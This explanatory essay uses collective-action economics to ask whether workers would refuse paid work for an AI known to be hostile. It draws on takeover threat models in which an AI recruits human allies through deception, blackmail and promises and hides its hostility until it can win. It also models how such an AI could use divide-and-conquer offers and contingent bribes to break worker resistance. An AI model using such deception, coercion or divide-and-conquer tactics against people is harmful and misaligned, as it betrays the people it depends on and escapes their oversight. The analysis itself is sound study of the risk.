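# Would workers stop working for an AI they knew to be hostile? Free riding, hidden preferences and sudden mass refusal

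## What it would mean to stop working for a hostile AI

The theory of collective action, a part of economics and political science, studies when people who share an interest manage to act on it together. Its standard cases are strikes, boycotts and revolutions. It also applies to a question that writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have mostly raised in passing. Suppose an AI system turned out to be hostile to people but still needed them, and paid them, to mine its ores, run its power stations and repair its machines. Would they stop working for it?

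Each worker would have a reason to want the AI stopped and a reason to keep earning a wage. Their choice might also depend heavily on what they expected other workers to do, so knowing how many people disliked the AI might not be enough to predict how many would stop working for it.

### The supposed situation

In this report, a hostile power is an employer or ruler whose success would gravely harm the people whose labor it uses. The hostile power considered here is an AI system, or several acting together. Withdrawal of labor means refusing to work for it by striking, quitting or declining the jobs it offers.

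Such a refusal has force only while the AI depends on people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposes a definition of the point at which that dependence would end. The definition covers a population of AI systems together with its chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself without limit after every human suddenly died. The systems would have to replace whatever wore out and also expand, which means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and building new power plants.

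The definition also depends on who does the work. An AI able to run a power station is still not self-sufficient if people run the power stations. The jobs at issue therefore include those that would make the AI self-sufficient, and someone who builds robots for a hostile AI is helping to end the period in which a strike could hurt it. In the same post for her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra thought it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. People disagree about how long that dependence could last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty.

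The question is limited to paid work that people could decline, for an AI that everyone knows is hostile. These limits exclude much of the help that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, and that they might win human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would get valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and in return would rent servers and buy property on the AIs' behalf. Other people, "unwitting, or allied", might help to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

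Most of these helpers fall outside the question, because the deceived do not know whom they serve and the blackmailed cannot freely decline. That leaves the people who knowingly accept the promise or the money. Even for them, the assumption that workers know the AI is hostile is optimistic. Karnofsky also expected hostile AIs to mostly behave themselves until they could win, and thought that the scale of the threat could stay ambiguous even after they had a base of their own. If he is right, an AI that everyone knows to be hostile and that is still hiring has either made a mistake or grown strong enough not to care who knows.

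The essay predates the wide use of AI chatbots, and the human helpers it describes are more like a few well-placed accomplices than a workforce. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility that a superintelligent AI would need even fewer, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Mass refusal would be nearly useless against such an AI, because two willing people are not hard to find. Whether workers would refuse therefore matters mainly for an AI that needs many workers.

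### Would people put up with it?

Cotra and Lee discussed that sort of AI in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra asked about a stage before the AI was self-sufficient, when perhaps a thousand people did unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought the number would have to be far larger. But he agreed that, given willing people, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do. He did not think people would put up with it, and said he hoped they wouldn't.

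That is both a prediction and a hope, and he gave no argument for either. Cotra said that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, "coerced people or willing defectors" become a serious concern.

A little polling supports Lee's prediction. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. eWeek, in *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, reported that 80 percent were unwilling, and ARY News, in *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026), reported that 15 percent were willing. The question was about an ordinary AI supervisor, so the share unwilling to work for a hostile one is probably higher. On the other hand, the question as reported named no wage, and it is easy to turn down a hypothetical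 job. Fifteen percent of American adults is also around forty million people, which may be more than the AI would need.

Workers may not find the equipment degrading when the time comes, either. In *The industrial explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a phase in which manual workers wear phones with cameras and microphones while AI systems watch what they do and advise them in real time. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, partly because people whose desk jobs had lost their value would move into manual work. In their account, this phase is an early stage of very fast economic growth and involves no hostile AI. If things went that way, many workers would already be wearing the equipment when the hostility came to light. Refusing would then mean quitting a job they had, with the office jobs gone.

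The opposite intuition is that people work for whoever pays. Semafor reported that AI safety activists have often warned that AI systems without bodies could be dangerous because they could pay humans to act for them. It was reporting on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can hire people. The advertised jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and one agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when it detected that supplies were low.

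Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, report that the platform claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. The 303 listings they collected on February 20 offered a median of $25 per worker and had drawn 50,953 applications. They also found that workers could not reliably tell what kind of employer they had. The platform's data described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come in through software channels.

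Later evidence weakens the case further. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 task listings from the end of May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman, and found only 72 labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779, and the audit did not cover whether anyone did the work. The site is therefore good evidence that very many people will apply for odd jobs from an employer they know nothing about, but it is hardly evidence of how they would respond to one they knew to be their enemy.

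A reader who commented on Karnofsky's essay made a better argument for Lee's side. Karnofsky had warned that AIs might act like people in civil wars and revolutions, who go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to act together and win. The reader replied that humans who saw signs of an AI takeover might also start resisting quickly, and that they would have a better reason to coordinate than the parties to a civil war, because the takeover would be bad for virtually everyone. But the reader conceded that humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is imperfect, and the main difficulty is whether a shared interest is enough to produce shared action.

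### Withholding work as one player

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has modeled a case in which people restrain a hostile AI by refusing to produce. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an artificial superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, say, and it wants zinc, which humans own. He works through a series of situations in which the human position gets steadily worse. In the bleakest one no government can punish the AI, people cannot flee to a rival, and the AI has just one opportunity to take from them, so that it gains nothing by keeping them prosperous for later. The moves come in this order:

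1. The humans produce either for trade, which creates a large surplus of zinc, or for subsistence, which yields only what they need themselves.
2. The AI sees what they have produced and then steals, trades or ignores them.
3. If the humans have produced only for subsistence and the AI wants to trade, it has to pay first. The humans make the zinc afterwards.

Thompson solves the game from the end backwards. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it, since stealing costs less than buying, and the humans get their worst result. If there is no surplus, stealing brings in so little that the AI does better to leave people alone. Its remaining option is to pay in advance. Let *E* stand for what the AI gains from a trade, *I* for what it gets by ignoring people, and β for its patience, a number between 0 and 1 by which it marks down a gain that arrives later. Paying in advance is worth β × *E* to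 it, so it pays if

β ≥ *I* / *E*.

Suppose trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6. The AI then pays whenever β is at least 0.6. In return, the humans keep their promise, because the AI would otherwise come back and seize what little they have. If they produce only for subsistence, they end up either trading for pay, which is their best result, or living poor but undisturbed. Both are better than being robbed of everything, so they produce for subsistence however patient the AI is. Thompson explains that the threat works because nobody can steal goods that do not yet exist.

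The ratio *I* / *E* measures how close the AI is to self-sufficiency by comparing how well it does without people to how well it does with them. As robots take over the work, *I* rises toward *E*, the ratio approaches 1, and even a very patient AI stops paying. Thompson notes that an AI better than humans at everything might still leave some jobs to them because its computing power had more valuable uses. In that case, a refusal to work would leave the AI worse off but would not stop it, and the fact that it hired people would not prove that it needed them.

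Thompson's model leaves out two things that matter for a strike against a hostile AI. One is harm from the work itself. In the model, humans do best when the AI pays and they deliver. But if the AI's success would gravely harm its own workers, the work they are paid for makes that AI stronger.

The model also leaves out disagreement among people. It treats "the humans" as a single player with one decision and one payoff. This does little harm to Thompson's argument, since any individual who piled up a surplus would lose it and so has a private reason not to. But once the AI offers pay, what is good for one person can differ from what is good for everyone, and a model with a single human player can't represent that difference. Thompson, who was asking a different question, assumes that people agree, but whether they could is in doubt here.

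### Two workers

The difficulty returns even with two workers. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only people working for a hostile AI, and the wage is worth 4 to each of them. Whoever refuses to work loses the wage. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the main point.

Suppose first that each refusal slows the AI somewhat, and that this slowdown is worth 3 to Anna and 3 to Ben, no matter who refused.

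| Free riding | Ben works | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna works** | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| **Anna refuses** | 3, 7 | 6, 6 |

If Ben works, Anna gets 4 by working and 3 by refusing. If Ben refuses, she gets 7 by working and 6 by refusing. Whatever he does, she gets 1 more by working, and the same is true for him. So both work and get 4 each, although they would each get 6 if both refused. This is free riding, which means leaving a shared sacrifice to others because one benefits from it either way. A promise from Ben to refuse would not help, because even if Anna believed him, she would still prefer to work and get 7. To change her choice, someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by paying her a little more than 1 to refuse.

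Suppose instead that the AI can carry on with one worker but not with none. Then it stops only if all the workers refuse, and stopping it is worth 6 to each of them.

| Coordination | Ben works | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna works** | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **Anna refuses** | 0, 4 | 6, 6 |

Anna now wants to do whatever Ben does. Working is worth 4 to her either way, while refusing is worth 6 if he also refuses and nothing if he works. This is a coordination problem, because each would refuse if the other did, but not alone. Both working and both refusing are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do. If Anna thinks Ben will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 6*p* to her on average, so she refuses when *p* is above two thirds. A believable promise from Ben to refuse could therefore persuade her to refuse too. In the free-riding case she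 would work whatever the value of *p*, because working is always worth 1 more to her than refusing.

In each table, Anna and Ben get 4 each if they both work and 6 each if they both refuse, so their shared interest in stopping the AI is the same. The tables differ only in what happens when one works and the other refuses. The reader's argument from common interest therefore cannot settle by itself whether workers would stop, because it applies equally to workers who were certain to carry on and to workers who needed only some reassurance to stop. A real workforce could easily contain both sorts, and among thousands of workers, one person's choice would seldom decide the outcome the way Anna's does once Ben has refused.

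Three more ideas describe how people in the second situation might move from working to refusing, or fail to. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must refuse before that person does. Anna's threshold is one in the coordination table, but in the free-riding table no number of others is enough. A private preference is what someone would choose in a secret ballot, and a public preference is what they tell or show others. If Ben grumbles only at home, Anna will set *p* too low. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Anna may go to work even if she is quite sure that Ben wants to refuse, because she doubts he knows that she wants to refuse too.

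## Why one worker's refusal can seem pointless

Anna's choice mattered because there was only one other worker. Suppose instead that a million people work for the hostile AI, and that they all know what its success would mean and would all be better off if it failed. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known reason to expect them to keep working anyway.

### Olson's argument

Social scientists of his time mostly assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on their own interest. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even if everyone in the group is rational and agrees on both the goal and the means. Applied to the million workers, his argument runs like this:

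1. If the AI fails, everyone escapes the harm, including those who worked for it to the end. Its failure is a public good, which means a benefit that a group cannot feasibly keep from any of its members.
2. Refusing costs the refuser their pay, and perhaps a penalty as well.
3. In a large workforce, one refusal has no noticeable effect on whether the AI fails.
4. Since nobody notices it, one refusal does not lead others to refuse either.
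5. Each worker therefore gets the same benefit whether they refuse or not, but bears the cost only if they refuse. A rational worker stays.

Step 4 is needed because a worker might think that if they give in, everyone will. Olson compared this worker to a firm in a competitive market. Such a firm raises output even though the price would collapse if the others followed, because no competitor reacts to a change too small to see. The comparison is weaker for a strike, because people on a shift can see that someone is missing, and threshold models describe how a few visible refusals might spread.

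Olson thought the argument applied to unselfish people too. A farmer who put other farmers' interests above his own still would not cut his output to raise the price of grain, because his sacrifice would not noticeably help anyone. Olson wrote that people would probably consider someone "more of a crank than a saint" for trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

He allowed for two exceptions. Small groups can sometimes act together, because each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile and because friends can shame a shirker. Large groups can act together if they have coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards only for people who contribute or punishments only for people who don't. Guilt can be a selective incentive if only those who failed to do their part feel it.

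Olson's main evidence came from American labor unions. In the first four months under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, employees voted by secret ballot on whether union membership should be compulsory in their workplaces. The unions won all but four of 664 elections, with more than 90 percent of employees in favor. Yet attendance at union meetings was often below 5 percent. Olson thought the two were consistent, because each member wanted a strong union but knew that one more person at a meeting would not make it stronger. It therefore made sense to stay at home and vote for a rule that bound everyone.

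These ballots suggest that people who would not act alone will often vote to bind themselves along with everybody else. Even if hardly any of the million workers would quit on their own, a large majority might still back a law against working for the AI. The law would need a government still able to enforce it. The ballots were also about dues and membership, and a worker would lose far more by giving up a job.

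Strikes are hard to sustain because each worker is tempted to keep working. When some walk out, labor becomes scarcer, so those who stay, and any strikebreakers, are if anything paid more than before, while the strikers earn nothing. Olson thought this explained why unions had relied so heavily on picket lines, compulsory membership and sometimes violence. An employer could strengthen the temptation by offering bonuses to those who keep working.

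### Tullock's revolutionaries

Gordon Tullock, another economist, applied the same reasoning to revolts. In Tullock (1971), *The paradox of revolution*, the overthrow of a bad government is a public good, and joining the revolt is dangerous. What separates a rebel's prospects from those of a person who stays at home is therefore almost entirely private. Translated to a worker deciding whether to refuse, and with *p* as the chance that the AI fails, the private gain from refusing is roughly

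*p* × reward − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected injury + enjoyment.

The reward might be a good position in whatever order comes afterwards. The penalty applies only if the AI survives to impose it. "Enjoyment" covers the excitement of taking part, which Tullock included but did not expect to matter much. The formula leaves out the harm the AI would do to the worker if it won. Preventing that harm is a public good, which Tullock left out because one person's effect on the outcome was too small to count.

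So being worse does not in itself make a ruler more likely to face a revolt. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, rebuilt Tullock's argument in a single model and upheld this part of it, finding nothing in the logic of individual choice that links how badly a population suffers to how likely it is to revolt. Likewise, proof that the AI was more dangerous than the million workers had thought would not by itself make any of them more likely to quit.

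Tullock expected the main threat to a dictator to come from his inner circle, whose members are few, individually powerful and well placed to collect a reward. A hostile AI might face a roughly similar threat from a handful of engineers whose absence would halt a chip factory. Each of them could change the outcome, and the group would be small enough for them to watch one another.

Apolte thought Tullock had overlooked something, because crowds do sometimes seem to bring down governments. Whether or not a revolt succeeds, some people get a reward from taking part, such as the feeling of having been present at a historic moment. If taking part requires little enough effort and risk, such rewards can set off an unplanned mass revolt.

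In the economist Timur Kuran's version of the theory (Kuran 1989, *Sparks and prairie fires*), people also ignore their own negligible effect on the outcome, but they suffer when they publicly support something they privately oppose. Kuran pointed out that private convictions make no difference in the theory of revolution Tullock published in 1974, so someone would join a revolution they found abhorrent as soon as it benefited them more than loyalty. During the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, many of the Shah's supporters did change sides as he weakened, but some stayed loyal at great personal risk even after he had fallen.

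The discomfort of helping an enemy gives workers a reason to refuse that does not shrink as the workforce grows, because each person who helps feels it. But workers would weigh it against their wage, and Kuran's theory does not quantify it.

### How much one refusal must change

Tullock dropped the public good because its effect on one person's decision was tiny. Whether he was entitled to do so depends on how tiny it is compared with the cost. For a worker who cares only about their own welfare, and sets aside the discomfort Kuran described, refusing is worthwhile if

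own stake × change in the chance of disaster > pay lost + penalty.

Suppose a worker would lose $20,000 by refusing, perhaps because the next best job pays that much less over a year, and would face no penalty. They value escaping the disaster at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use for preventing one death. Refusing would then be worth the money only if it cut the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500 ($20,000 divided by $10 million).

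One worker in a million is very unlikely to change the outcome. Suppose that the AI fails only if at least half of its million workers refuse. One worker is then pivotal, meaning that their choice decides the result, only if exactly 499,999 of the others refuse. If the worker thinks every number of other refusals, from none to all, is equally likely, the chance of that is one in a million. Refusing would then cost the worker $20,000 for $10 worth of safety.

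Even if the worker values their survival at $100 million, refusing is worth only $100. A purely self-interested person would refuse only if they valued their survival at $20 billion or more, and hardly anyone could pay anything close to that to save their own life. Refusing is worth even less if workers are interchangeable, because the AI can fill the vacant job and the refusal may delay it only by the time it takes to hire someone.

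In a small group, one person's chance of deciding the outcome can be far from zero. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) works through a case with ten people, of whom three must revolt for a government to fall. Its fall is worth 1 to each person, and each person's cost of joining is between 0 and 1 and known only to them. If they all expect the others to stay at home, nobody joins. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone with a cost below about 0.28 joins. Each person then has about a 28 percent chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, which would make their own decision decisive, so joining is worthwhile at any cost up to about 0.28. In this equilibrium the revolt succeeds about 57 percent of the time, even though everyone is self-interested and nobody exaggerates their own influence.

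Lohmann was replying to sociologists who had explained the East German protests of 1989 by supposing that people overestimated how much their presence mattered. Her example does not depend on people making that mistake. She accepted that very large turnouts are harder to explain, and more than 300,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on one Monday in November 1989.

### Counting other people's lives

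The $20 billion that no selfish worker could reach is within easy reach of one who cares very slightly about other people. Suppose that the worker gives each of the 8 billion other people alive one millionth of the weight they give themselves. This is not saintly. It means that they would pay $10 to save a stranger's life. If the disaster would kill everyone, the worker's stake becomes

8 billion × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion,

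and their own $10 million hardly affects the total. Dividing the $20,000 by $80 billion gives 0.25 in a million. A refusal that lowers the chance of disaster by that much saves 2,000 lives on average, at $10 each. At the one-in-a-million chance above, refusing is worth $80,000 to this worker, which is four times what it costs.

Economists and political scientists have made this argument about voting, where Olson's logic also seems to imply that no one should vote. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued that the chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people who benefit from a better government rises in proportion to it. For a voter who cares a little about others, these effects roughly cancel, so voting can be as worthwhile in a large country as in a small one.

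The argument is stronger for a worker than for a voter in one respect, because the invented workforce has 8,000 potential victims for every worker, while a US national election has about two residents for every voter. But voting takes about an hour, and nobody else can cast an abstainer's vote.

The calculation also depends on what the worker expects the others to do. The table below uses the same invented rule, that the AI fails if half of the million workers refuse, and does not account for workers being replaced.

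| What the worker believes about the others | Chance of being pivotal | Value of refusing, selfish worker | Value of refusing, slightly altruistic worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refuses with a 50 percent chance | 1 in 1,250 | $8,000 | $64 million |
| Any number of refusals is equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $80,000 |
| Each refuses with a 49 percent chance | practically zero | practically nothing | practically nothing |

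The result is fragile, as the bottom row shows. If the worker is sure that each of the others has an independent 49 percent chance of refusing, then about 490,000 will refuse, give or take a thousand or so, and the strike is certain to fall short. The middle row is more realistic, because few people could be that sure about a million strangers. But someone who is confident that hardly anyone will refuse has little reason to refuse, however much they care about humanity.

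Refusing to work differs from voting in how low participation affects each person's influence. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued that turnout partly corrects itself, because when few people vote, each vote is more likely to decide the result, which draws some voters back. But if a strike needs a fixed number of people to succeed, one more refusal is less likely to be decisive when few others are refusing.

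Olson's claim that even an unselfish person would not contribute is therefore too strong, because he treated an effect too small to notice as no effect at all. If the stakes are large enough, a reduction in risk that nobody could perceive may still be worth a year's pay, though probably few people decide this way. A worker with a mortgage is unlikely to multiply one in a million by 8 billion people. Most people also find it hard to feel the difference between one chance in a million and one in a hundred million, though here that difference would change whether refusing is worth the lost pay.

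### "Someone else will do it"

A worker can accept all this and still say that the AI will hire the next applicant. If the AI would find an equally good replacement nine times out of ten, one refusal does a tenth as much. The slightly altruistic worker's refusal is then worth $8,000, which is less than it costs. It would break even if the AI found a replacement 75 percent of the time. Many people applied for the odd jobs on RentAHuman, so the AI could plausibly have a queue of willing applicants.

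The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway may also make people feel less guilty about doing it. Two sets of experiments give evidence on how far people act on this excuse.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters paid for the upkeep of any that participants saved. When people decided alone, 45.9 percent would let a mouse die for 10 euros or less. When a buyer and a seller bargained over it, 72.2 percent of sellers would, and in a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9 percent would. Traders in the larger market could tell themselves that if they held back, somebody else would make the deal. But markets also differ from private decisions in other ways, such as letting traders share the guilt, so the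 experiment does not show how much of the difference came from that excuse.

Falk, Szech and Jana Neuber ran a cleaner test in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one of the eight took the money, all eight mice died. One member's refusal could therefore save the mice only if the other seven also refused. If each of those seven had a 46 percent chance of taking the money, as in the earlier study, they would all refuse about once in 75 times. A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters replaced the mice with a donation to charity, and it grew stronger when people repeated the decision. People's beliefs about how likely their own choice was to decide the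 outcome explained much of the difference.

The group rule resembles the situation workers would face if a hostile AI needed only one willing worker, which is the least favorable case for refusal. But the groups were small, the sums were modest and the victims were mice. Participants weren't deciding about their own lives or jobs they depended on. Even in the groups, a good number of people turned the money down, although doing so would very probably save no mice.

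Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, found that people did not use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, they were more likely to choose selfishly if someone else could take their place. Workers' behavior might therefore depend on whether their neighbors saw working for the AI as a betrayal or as an ordinary way to pay the rent. If everyone knew the AI was hostile, neighbors would probably be more inclined to see the work as a betrayal, though workers could still point to families who needed the money.

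### What people do when they expect others to act

According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's conclusion that large groups will not contribute voluntarily became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Laboratory experiments do not support it, at least for small groups.

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student kept was worth one point to that student, while each token put into a common project gave 0.4 points to all four members. Each student ended with 20 points if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. Yet each student always earned more by keeping their own tokens, just as Anna earned more by working in the free-riding case. The students then filled in a table of how much they would contribute for every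 possible average contribution by the other three.

About half the participants were conditional cooperators, meaning they gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them again. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk (2018) reviewed 17 replications in *Conditional Cooperation* and found that conditional cooperators were the most common type in those too.

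If workers are like these students, many of them would give up a private advantage to match what their colleagues do. Anna would refuse if Ben did, though she would earn more by working. People like her face a coordination problem rather than a free-rider problem, so believable news that others are refusing can change what they do. The free riders would keep working regardless, and they might be enough if the AI needed only a third of its workforce. Most conditional cooperators also gave a little less than the others' average, so contributions tend to fall when a group plays repeatedly. A strike that lasted for months could weaken in the same way.

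Some of this generosity may come from misunderstanding the game. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, and found that many still matched what the computers gave. These people were not matching out of fairness to the computers, and it is hard to say how much of the matching among humans also comes from confusion.

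Evidence from outside the laboratory points in a different direction. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked Hong Kong university students whether they planned to join the city's annual July 1 march in 2016 and how many other students they thought would, with a reward for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset of the students what others were planning. Some learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had thought, and others learned that fewer did. After the march, the researchers found out who had gone.

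An earlier version of the paper was titled *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* Protest is a strategic complement if people become more willing to join as others do, and a strategic substitute if they become less willing because the others seem able to manage without them. Protest turned out to be a substitute. Students who raised their estimate of the turnout were less likely to march, and those who lowered it were more likely to.

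This suggests that an organizer who announces that most of the workforce is about to walk out may persuade some workers that they need not join. In Lohmann's example the effect could go either way, because a person's chance of being pivotal rises with expected turnout while turnout is well short of the number needed, and falls once it is well past that number. Where almost nobody refuses, expecting more people to refuse would therefore make each worker's refusal more likely to matter. The Hong Kong march also differed from refusing work. It was a familiar, legal event that took an afternoon, and students who stayed at home could have thought it would be large enough without them. They were not working for the government they opposed, whereas a worker who stays on the job is actively helping the AI.

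Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Political Activists as Free Riders* (2021), Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel and colleagues told party canvassers in a European country how many of their fellow members intended to canvass. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought canvassed less. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), the same researchers gave supporters of two opposed German movements high or low official estimates of turnout at a coming protest. A higher estimate for their own side made right-leaning supporters less willing to attend and left-leaning supporters more willing. The researchers thought the left-leaning supporters cared more about the social side of taking part. The protest study measured whether people intended to go, not whether they went.

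Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore seems to depend on the people and on what they get from acting together, and none of these studies involved giving up a wage. Workers who know one another might behave more like the left-leaning protesters, or the students who matched contributions, than like canvassers reading a figure in a survey. A second Hong Kong experiment gives this some support. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and colleagues offered some students a paid task that required attending a march, and varied how many of their classmates got the same offer. The students who went were more likely to protest again a year later, but only if enough of their classmates had got the offer too.

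## How an employer can buy workers one at a time

So far Anna, Ben and the million workers have faced a wage that nobody chose, but a hostile AI would set the wage itself. It might understand why workers hesitate, and it could offer different people different terms, or make one person's pay depend on what the others do. Economists study such offers as contracts with externalities, which are contracts that affect people outside the deal. Here, everyone who takes a job makes the AI stronger, which also hurts the people who turned the job down.

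*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives a well-known example in which a monopolist has 100 customers and a rival could survive only by serving at least 15 of them. The monopolist needs only 86 customers to sign a promise to buy from nobody else, because the remaining 14 are too few to support a rival. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival whatever she does, so she loses nothing by signing. She signs, and so does everyone else.

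An employer could shut out other employers in the same way. Suppose a town has 100 workers and a human-run farm that needs 15 of them to bring in its harvest. If the AI hires 86, the farm closes, and the other 14 must choose between the AI and no job.

The customers sign for nothing only because each expects the rest to sign. A customer who expected the rival to come would want compensation for giving up the rival's lower prices. In a follow-up note in 2000, Rasmusen and colleagues wrote that such contracts normally cost a firm too much and are profitable only under limited conditions.

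### Why the harm drops out of the wage

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, brought many cases of this kind into one model. Whoever makes the offers has to pay each person just enough to make signing as good as refusing, given that everyone else signs. For a worker, let *w* be the AI's wage, *o* what the worker could earn elsewhere, and *V* the harm the worker suffers if the AI succeeds. If enough others sign for the AI to succeed anyway, the worker signs when

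*w* − *V* ≥ *o* − *V*.

The harm appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *w* ≥ *o*. Free riding therefore lets the employer hire a worker who dreads the AI's victory for the same wage as one who doesn't mind it. If the farm has closed, *o* may be close to zero.

Segal showed that when signing hurts people who don't sign, the party making the offers tends to sign up more people than would be best for the whole group, including itself. His examples include "yellow dog" contracts, in which workers agreed not to join unions that would have strengthened their joint bargaining position.

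### Paying a few people well

The workers might try to escape the trap by agreeing on what to expect. In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) assumed away coordination failure and studied an unwelcome employer, where workers who refuse its contracts are better off the more of them refuse. Some invented numbers illustrate how such an employer can still succeed.

Suppose Anna, Ben and a third worker, Carla, support themselves by trading with one another. This life is worth 10 to each of them while all three keep it up, 6 to each if only two do, and 2 to anyone left alone. The AI offers Anna 11. She gains by accepting, no matter what the others do, because staying out is never worth more than 10. Once she has gone, Ben would get at most 6 by staying out, so he accepts 7. Carla would then get only 2 on her own, so she accepts 3. The AI has paid 21 for three people whose independent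 life was worth 30, and only Anna is better off than before.

Anna gains 1 while Ben and Carla lose 10 between them, so she would refuse if she gave their losses even a fifth of the weight she gives her own gain. But she may use the excuse about replacement again, because she suspects that the AI will make its good offer to Ben instead.

In Genicot and Ray's model, the employer first makes good offers to several people at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with much worse offers, close to the lowest value that life outside its employment could have. If the employer can return to the same people repeatedly, they can sometimes resist for a while, but they eventually give in and end up worse off than if everyone had stayed free.

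Economists call this approach "divide and conquer". In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan (2025) showed that in a large class of such models it is the best plan for an employer that assumes people will settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the employer.

Requiring the employer to make everyone the same offer would make this approach harder. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, found that a ban on unequal offers reduces the number of deals when people become keener to sign as others sign, as Ben and Carla do, but has little or no effect when they become less keen.

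Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the monopolist's version in a laboratory. When the seller had to treat buyers alike, letting the buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely and the seller's offers more generous. When buyers could talk but the seller could make unequal offers, exclusion became more likely. Talking may therefore help workers much less when their employer bargains with each of them separately.

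Secrecy may work against the employer. Ben settles for 7 because he knows Anna has left. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide and conquer can work when everyone sees all the offers but not when people see only their own, provided that an unexpected offer doesn't change what they believe the others were offered. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, secret offers also weakened the seller. A hostile AI would therefore have reason to publicize its best-paid recruits. But the experiment's subjects were buyers in a laboratory, and they weren't deciding whether to help an enemy.

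### A bonus the employer never pays

An employer can do even better if it can make each person's pay depend on what everyone else does. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004) describes such an offer for votes. A developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbors at a price that would leave them worse off, and needs two of them to vote yes. She promises each a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes. Since two votes would have been enough, none was decisive, so she gets the land and pays only three pennies for the votes.

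The same offer works on a workforce. Suppose the hostile AI has 100 workers and needs 60, each worker loses *V* if it wins, and none has another job to go to.

Take first a flat wage of $1. There are two kinds of stable outcome:

- All 100 work and the AI wins. One person's refusal would not stop it and would cost that person $1.
- Exactly 59 work and the AI fails. Those 59 keep collecting their dollar. Each of the other 41 could earn a dollar too, but would then be the 60th worker and bring *V* on themselves, so they stay away.

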